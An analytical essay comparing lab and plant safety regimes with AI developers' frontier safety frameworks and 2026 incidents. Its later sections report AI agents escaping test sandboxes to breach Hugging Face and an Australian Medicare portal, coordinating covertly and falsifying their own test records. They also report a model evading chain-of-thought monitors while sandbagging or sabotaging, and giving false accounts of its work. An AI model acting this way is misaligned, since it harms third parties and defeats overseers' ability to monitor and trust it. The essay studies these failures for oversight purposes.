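Nobody knows how many laboratory accidents and near misses go unreported. When the Chemical Safety Board published its study in 2011, the United States had no national system for recording such incidents in universities. The board had gathered preliminary information on 120 university incidents since 2001, or about 12 a year. It cited an estimate of more than 110,000 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in academic laboratories. If there were only 120 incidents, the rate was about one a year for every 9,000 researchers. That is hard to believe, because the Texas Tech groups alone had two near misses and an explosion in about three years.

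Students and postdoctoral researchers told the National Research Council committee that they did not feel able to raise safety concerns with colleagues or supervisors, and that they feared consequences for trying to change things. The fear is understandable, because a student depends on one professor for money, a degree and references. These accounts explain why someone might keep quiet but don't show how many people do.

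### Would plant-style rules stifle research?

Many researchers object that procedures from industry would slow down work meant to try new things. A chemist may change a reaction several times a week, too often for a lab to review every change as a plant would. Some professors also regard inspections as an intrusion on academic freedom. Researchers already have a heavy administrative load. In a 2012 survey, those with grants reported spending less than 60 percent of their research time on actual research.

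The safety bodies accept part of this objection. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says that industrial guidelines may need modification for university laboratories, and that a central safety office probably will not understand the particular hazards of every experiment. The board's *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident* adds that the explosives research should continue and thrive, but within a strong safety culture.

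Laboratories can match the amount of review to the danger. The National Research Council recommends that researchers write a hazard analysis in their notebooks before an experiment. A group can also decide in advance which changes need a professor's approval. With a 50-milligram limit, for example, students could make and test many small batches freely and would have to ask only before making a larger one. That conversation might take ten minutes, whereas the Texas Tech accident stopped the research for months. At CDC, scientists could have used a harmless strain for the first trial with little loss to the research.

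Hazard review works only for dangers that somebody knows about. In August 1996 Karen Wetterhahn, a Dartmouth College chemist who specialised in toxic metals, spilled a drop or more of dimethylmercury on her gloved hand. She was following the accepted precautions, which included latex gloves, and would probably have passed any review. Tests later showed that the liquid goes through latex almost immediately. She died of mercury poisoning ten months after the spill.

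The other common proposal is to let people report mistakes without being punished. The best-known model is in US aviation, where pilots and others have been able to report near misses confidentially since 1976. NASA runs the system, rather than the aviation regulator. It removes the reporter's contact details and passes on warnings about hazards. The regulator cannot normally use the reports to punish anyone. People sent in more than 70,000 reports in 2012.

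That number shows that people use the system, but not how many accidents it prevents. The evidence from medicine is no stronger. After an influential report on medical errors in 2000, research on patient safety increased and its main subject shifted from malpractice to culture. The National Research Council says it is hard to know whether patients became safer, because many things affect rates of illness and death. In its summary, though, it says promoting safety culture has already "yielded benefits" in aviation and health care. The council does not offer a controlled comparison of laboratories with and without hazard reviews or blame-free reporting, so the case for either in research rests mostly on analogy and on accidents like the one at Texas Tech.

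CDC sent its staff a mixed message about blame. Frieden told Congress that he wanted a culture of open reporting and that more reports could be a sign of improvement. He also promised "appropriate personnel action" against people who had contributed to the incidents, could have prevented them or had not reported them properly. Punishing people for failing to report a mistake may encourage reporting, but punishing them for the mistake itself gives them a reason to hide it. The scientist who found anthrax on the plate on 13 June had helped to read the same plates too early a week before, and could have sterilised them without telling anyone.

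## AI developers' own rules and three OpenAI release decisions

At the CDC and Texas Tech, researchers could begin dangerous work without approval from anyone outside the experiment. Several leading AI developers have written rules that require such approval for their most capable models. These rules include OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Each company can change its own rules.

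### How a test result moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. For each, OpenAI defines two qualitative thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

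Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests, having decided in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached the threshold or order a closer study, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory trials by an outside organisation.

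The group may clear a model whose scores stay below the preset levels, but the framework does not specify what it would take to clear one that scores above them. The group weighs all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, which is reasonable because the tests only approximate real danger. However, a drug company that wants to set aside a failed result has to show what went wrong with the test, and OpenAI has no equivalent rule.

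When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, what protects against it and how much risk remains. The advisory group then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group is OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a drug company's quality unit, but it only advises leaders who are also responsible for the company's commercial success, whereas a quality unit itself decides what happens to a batch.

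At the High threshold, OpenAI can keep developing a model under tighter security but cannot release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical threshold, it must stop development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough, and those safeguards must then protect the model during development too.

OpenAI does not define "sufficiently" numerically. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 edition, calls that edition clearly better than its predecessor, partly because it covers the risk that a model misbehaves inside the company. But the critique also points out that OpenAI never states how confident it must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

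OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the test results and its reasons for releasing, with redactions where necessary. Any employee can report a suspected breach through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate the report. Staff can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, so an employee who saw a test go badly can at least check what the group heard about it. This could matter because internal accounts can be wrong. At Davis-Besse, for example, the plant newsletter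 announced a successful cleaning while acid remained on the vessel head.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists, among the features these policies share, a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the right protections are ready. Anthropic used to make this commitment but dropped it in version 3.0 of its policy, which it published on 24 February and describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

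Anthropic now relies more on disclosure in place of the pledge. It publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and how well it controls them, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the company's board. The trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also has to brief the trust regularly.

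*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives the new version qualified support. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would break. It values the reports and the roadmap, although both rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

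Some critics regard the change as a broken promise. One commenter in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalls that Anthropic employees repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it.

Davis-Besse offers some support for GovAI's view, because the strict shutdown rule for nozzle leaks gave the company a reason to blame flanges instead. A pledge to stop training could similarly tempt a developer to decide that a worrying model falls just short of the threshold. But after Davis-Besse, the NRC kept the shutdown rule and improved its inspections. Anthropic has removed its pledge, and outside reviewers can tell the company that a model is dangerous but cannot force it to stop training.

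Anthropic has also published some of its own lapses. *Provision record*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes Anthropic admitting that it finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second lapse is more serious, because a poorly run capability test can make a dangerous model look safe.

The edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* before version 3 let staff report breaches anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under that edition, the officer and the chief executive received the test results and decided whether a model had crossed a threshold.

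### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", which resemble OpenAI's thresholds, and places an alert threshold below each one. Under its Frontier Safety Framework (2025), a model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. One or more of Google's internal safety councils then approve the plan. A council must also accept a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level.

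The alert threshold is a good idea because it gives people time to prepare before the real limit. A plant does something similar when it sets a pump's alarm point above the lowest flow allowed by its accident analysis. But DeepMind does not commit to a particular action when the alert threshold is reached. The response plan may or may not put development or release on hold.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
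|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the result | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (before version 3); the trust now gets regular briefings | Internal safety councils |
| Who decides | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (before version 3) | Internal safety councils |
| Must work stop? | No release at High without safeguards; development halts at Critical until OpenAI specifies a safeguard standard | Not if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor | The response plan may include a hold |
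| What the company publishes | Results and reasons for major releases, with redactions | Risk Reports and a safety roadmap | No general promise; it aims to tell governments about an uncontrolled, material risk to public safety |
| How staff report a breach | Raising Concerns Policy | Anonymous report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (before version 3) | The framework sets out no channel |

All three companies make the final decision internally. Their rules deal mainly with catastrophic capabilities, so a model can behave badly in ways that no threshold covers.

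### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

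The update's answers to OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new version before release thought its behaviour was slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.

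OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy before, but the tests the company used to decide on releases did not measure it. The company had to choose whether to act on good results or on a vague sense that something was wrong. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were particularly poor at catching sycophancy because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this weakened another training signal that had limited sycophancy. The company was therefore using people's approval both to shape the update and to judge it, so any flaw that pleased users could get through both steps.

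The testers were in much the same position as someone who notices a hot bearing on a generator that has passed its test, except that they had no earlier readings for comparison and no description of the fault they might be seeing.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only a tester's impression and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try updates early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

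The first promise is the most important and the hardest to check. If testers feel uneasy about half of all good updates, blocking every update they doubt would hold back too many good ones, and managers would soon start overruling the testers again. OpenAI could find out how often testers doubt good updates by logging each doubt, who overruled it and how the release turned out, and an auditor would want the same log.

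OpenAI had no acceptance criterion for sycophancy in GPT-4o, so in a narrow sense the model never failed a test. OpenAI published the testers' doubts in unusual detail, but only after users had found the problem.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold, August 2026

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this possibility.

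A model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had published this wording 16 months earlier, so it had fixed the criterion before the test. But it had not defined how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they must be, and someone still had to decide whether the results met the criterion.

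The framework requires a halt for a model that has reached Critical. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the model needs additional safeguards during development, and the advisory group can order a closer study of a model that may be near the threshold. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A nuclear plant has no such partial option for a doubtful pump, which is either operable or inoperable. OpenAI's partial pause is easier to defend because OpenAI was unsure how dangerous the model was, and work in a secure enough environment could be acceptable either way. But this depends on the environment being secure, and in July OpenAI's agents had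 broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

OpenAI adopted a much clearer rule for individual alarms. Automated monitors watch Astra whenever it uses tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of the presumption of operability at a US reactor. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

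In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still working on the new version on 18 August. OpenAI did not mention a finished rewrite in either of its announcements about Astra in early September. It therefore seems to have judged its first Critical model under rules it had meant to replace beforehand.

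On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have described those flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

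OpenAI's handling of the capability test was fairly good. It reported its doubt within a day, ran more tests and published a result that was inconvenient for a company about to sell the model. A developer looking for an excuse could have disputed the meaning of "many".

### Was Astra safe enough to release?

OpenAI also decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough and released the model on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more people who defend computer systems.

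The table gives some of the results OpenAI published in *Path to Astra* and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), alongside those of the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these tests leave out the released product's additional safeguards.

| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
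| Tried to get around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked planted targets instead of solving the assigned problem | 55% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in simulated office work, under rules on when to ask the user | 8% | 3% |

Astra did better than Sol on every line, but OpenAI published no limit that Astra had to meet on these tests, so the comparison doesn't show whether it was good enough. Sol attacked the planted targets in more than half of its runs, so a model could improve on it considerably and still be dangerous. Comparing each model with the last can also hide a low standard, much as Grand Gulf's pump could pass once the plant adopted the pump's weaker performance as the baseline.

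OpenAI stated that it wanted the model to respect every warning and access barrier. By that standard, Astra failed the test in 19 percent of runs, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company says that the test mainly covers low-stakes situations and that its other controls would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. This may well be right, but OpenAI gives no failure rate that would have blocked the release, so outsiders can't tell whether 19 percent was well within the acceptable range or close to the limit.

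The refusal rate also needs careful interpretation, because an attacker can try more than once. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). OpenAI relies on other safeguards to catch such an attacker, including filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, measured repeated attempts directly for another kind of attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5 percent of cases against Astra, compared with 27 percent against Sol.

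The zeros do not rule out rare failures, which a test can easily miss. OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September to stress that an absence of failures in these tests does not show that Astra will respect restrictions elsewhere. OpenAI logs such changes in the card, where it also reports that it had set up a health test wrongly and corrected Astra's scores.

One published result was worse for Astra than for Sol. OpenAI's monitors work partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade the monitors.

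OpenAI answers that these failures occurred mostly when testers told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. But monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on to release the model. If the monitors are less reliable, a low number of alarms is weaker evidence of good behaviour, including in some of the results OpenAI cites in Astra's favour. For example, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in a simulation of work inside the company, but graders judged its behaviour by reading its chain of thought.

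An outside test also reversed OpenAI's ranking of Astra and Sol. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date" on the basis of its own tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a different scenario and found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which the model tampered with software that other people would install. The attacks were simulated, and the institute stressed that its tests did not attack any real systems.

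For Astra, OpenAI set the capability criterion in advance but published no pass mark for behaviour. It did publish unfavourable results, including a decline that few outsiders could have discovered on their own.

### GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about the work it had done.

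Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. These goals can conflict because a model can't always distinguish a fault it should work around from a restriction it should obey. If developers reward it for getting past broken tools, it may also learn to get past restrictions such as a locked folder. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

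Much of the rest comes from press reports. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the story. According to Mint, the Journal reported that OpenAI had planned an October release, and that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had and had not done. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards.

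The press mostly described the decision as a cancellation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes it more mildly, naming GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards. This confirms the decision first-hand but leaves open whether OpenAI will eventually release the model.

Jain's statement includes neither the scores nor the passing threshold. Since the summer, OpenAI had required models to pass certain alignment tests before internal use, so it may have set a threshold for GPT-6.1 Astra in advance. It may instead have judged the results too poor after seeing them. Neither the public nor a competitor that wants to know whether its own model has the same fault can tell which happened.

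The framework did not require OpenAI to say more, because it commits the company to publishing results only for major releases. Drug companies likewise do not have to tell the FDA about a bad batch they reject at the factory. But an FDA inspector can later open the file on that batch and check how the company investigated it.

OpenAI could reasonably object that publishing would punish it for being careful, since a company that releases a flawed model and says little may get less bad publicity than one that holds it back and publishes the failures. Details of the tests could also end up in the training data of later models, which might then learn to recognise the tests. These are good reasons to withhold the test questions but weaker reasons to withhold the failure rate and the limit, especially as OpenAI had just published dozens of such rates for GPT-6 Astra.

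Of the three decisions, this one most clearly shows a poor result stopping a release, but it also has the least published evidence. It suggests that OpenAI had learned something from GPT-4o. The company released an update in 2025 that users liked, despite doubts about its behaviour. In 2026 it held back a model because of its behaviour, even though the model got more work done and the delay must have cost much more than delaying the 2025 update would have.

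### New reviews since September 2026

On the day it announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on the rules.

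A month later OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The new version is based on five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly fell short on both. Testers can measure a model against a written description of good behaviour, but "honesty" is much harder to use as an acceptance criterion than 200 gallons a minute. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the document.

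In the November post, OpenAI describes three stages for a model: research in a sealed environment, use by its own staff, and release to the public. A model now needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The 2025 framework focused on public release, except for the most dangerous models. An earlier review should help, because the July break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, before any decision about a release.

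OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from the board's committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group receives a report on every covered model before release. The new wording could mean only that the group will not handle every routine internal step, or it could allow some models to advance without the group seeing their results.

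## AI test incidents of 2026 and how long they took to be reported

Developers' safety frameworks mostly cover tests that a company plans before a release. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers during testing. The frameworks' thresholds did not cover these failures, which were actions during a test rather than bad final scores, so staff had to interpret them without an acceptance criterion.

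| Incident | Event | Detection | Internal escalation | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, traced to the attack on 20 July | Responders began stopping tests on 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Unclear | 10 September | By 24 September |
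| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | July | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google's test | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Confirmed in September |

The public learned of Anthropic's earliest breach at least three months after it happened, and the delay was about four months in Google's case. The Medicare dates are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent gained access.

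### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack on it grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test with the models' usual cyber safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but the agents got out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 agents joined the attack.

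OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. Its technical report, published on 26 August, lists what its staff and monitors detected.

| Date | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a shared internal service as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Work continued |
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
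| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, closed the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving internal accounts | Began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack. The responders knew which test was responsible and that the agents were communicating, so detection worked that day, and the mistake was in deciding what to do next. Their decision is easier to understand because this was a test of hacking, and an alarm about hacking can look like a sign that such a test is working. But the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems instead of the targets in the test. The on-call staff apparently had no written rule that made this a reason to stop, and OpenAI began writing one after the attack.

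One team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know it existed or understand its significance. They treated the failure of the shared service as a security breach, repaired the service and let testing resume. The repair closed the flaws the agents had used, but the agents were still looking for others and were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

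The agents kept looking partly because the test was faulty. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A faulty test usually just produces wrong results, but this one gave capable agents a reason to try everything else within reach.

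The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions because they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check it for cheating. METR found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may refer to different records, but METR could not comment on the difference because it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Either way, investigators can no longer assume that the system they are testing will not alter its own test record, as they can when they test a pump.

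Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found some stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, as OpenAI said publicly a day later.

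Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

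Nobody noticed the breach for weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching its old test and training runs for similar incidents, and its security team had recorded this one by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Finding the breach took up to 54 of those days, and deciding to report it took at least 29.

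Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the warning through emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI wrote to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it in the meantime. It stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI knew about it, and Services Australia was responsible for only five of those days.

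The agency rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until 19 September, nine days after the email. A ministerial adviser suggested contacting the institute partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". By 24 September the breach was public and the government had launched a review, as The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) reported.

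Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff saw the matter as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

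Waiting for facts can be sensible because it avoids many false alarms, but it was a poor reason for delay here because Services Australia held much of the missing evidence. Once informed, its staff could search their own logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI's email left out. The FDA's three-day reporting limit for drugs already on sale deals with the same problem.

Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. To its credit, OpenAI searched for old incidents and reported one that nobody else had found. By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was using its models to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the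 search covers tests going back to November 2025.

A high number of notices may only mean that OpenAI looked hard for problems, just as a long list of recorded faults at a nuclear plant may only mean that its staff searched thoroughly. A better way to compare OpenAI with its competitors would be to check the same share of records from the same kind of test at each company and count the incidents found.

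### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and on 30 July it reported three. In each, a Claude model without its usual cyber safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a set-up mistake had left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they had no internet access, which may have led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

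Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss rare faults. If a company reviews 5 percent of its transcripts and three runs have gone wrong, it has only about a 14 percent chance of seeing any of them (1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 0.14). The earliest breach dated from April, but Anthropic only went back to check its past tests after another company's accident prompted it to.

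On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, disclosed a further case. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

At the October hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. The value of that search depends on how reliably the software that read them recognises a breach, which Orr's statement does not establish.

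### What the companies stopped, and for how long

OpenAI had fully blocked ExploitGym by 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running. Staff had therefore reported a complete shutdown six days too early, probably because OpenAI had no full list of what was running where. The company is now building tools to find and halt tests across all its systems, and it lets work with these models resume only case by case. In August, OpenAI separately paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules.

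Anthropic paused outside partners' cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of cyber test and most of the training had resumed. Some training environments, the sets of tasks on which a model practises, stayed paused until a person could review them or Anthropic had better monitoring software.

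Anthropic had interrupted its work on a larger scale earlier in the year, before it knew about any of the breaches. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. That month it also began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

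The 150 engineers' work began before Anthropic knew of the breaches, so it should not be counted as a response to them. It shows how a serious effort can miss the place where the next failure occurs. Anthropic says the programme overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

Anthropic has also introduced software that blocks an action if a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover every job in which a model can use tools. For the most serious alarms, the deadline for ruling out a false alarm is 30 minutes, as it is for Astra. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alarm.

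The 30-minute rule reverses what happened on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI also plans to specify which behaviours staff must escalate and who may halt or restart the work. Most of this was still under development as of the August report.

### Has anyone checked that the fixes work?

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This evidence is useful but weak, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it made the estimate, and it says hindsight made such behaviour easier to find in old records. A monitor that would have caught this incident may miss one that looks different. OpenAI could test the monitor better by having staff stage new kinds of misbehaviour without warning the people on call, then measuring how many the monitor catches and how long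 people take to stop the work. OpenAI plans regular automated checks of its security controls, which could do part of this testing.

Kwon also told the October hearing about one real case, in which the new alarms had allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for Medicare. If the figure is right, detection and reporting had become much faster. But an agent had again got into a government's systems, so OpenAI was still failing to keep its agents contained.

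METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies or its handling of the incident, so it can't show whether the fixes work. METR has since called for independent root cause investigations that would also assess whether a developer's countermeasures reliably address those causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

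Anthropic suspected that training tasks a model can pass only, or more easily, by cheating had led to the breaches by teaching models to cheat elsewhere. To test this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 such flawed environments and put it through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

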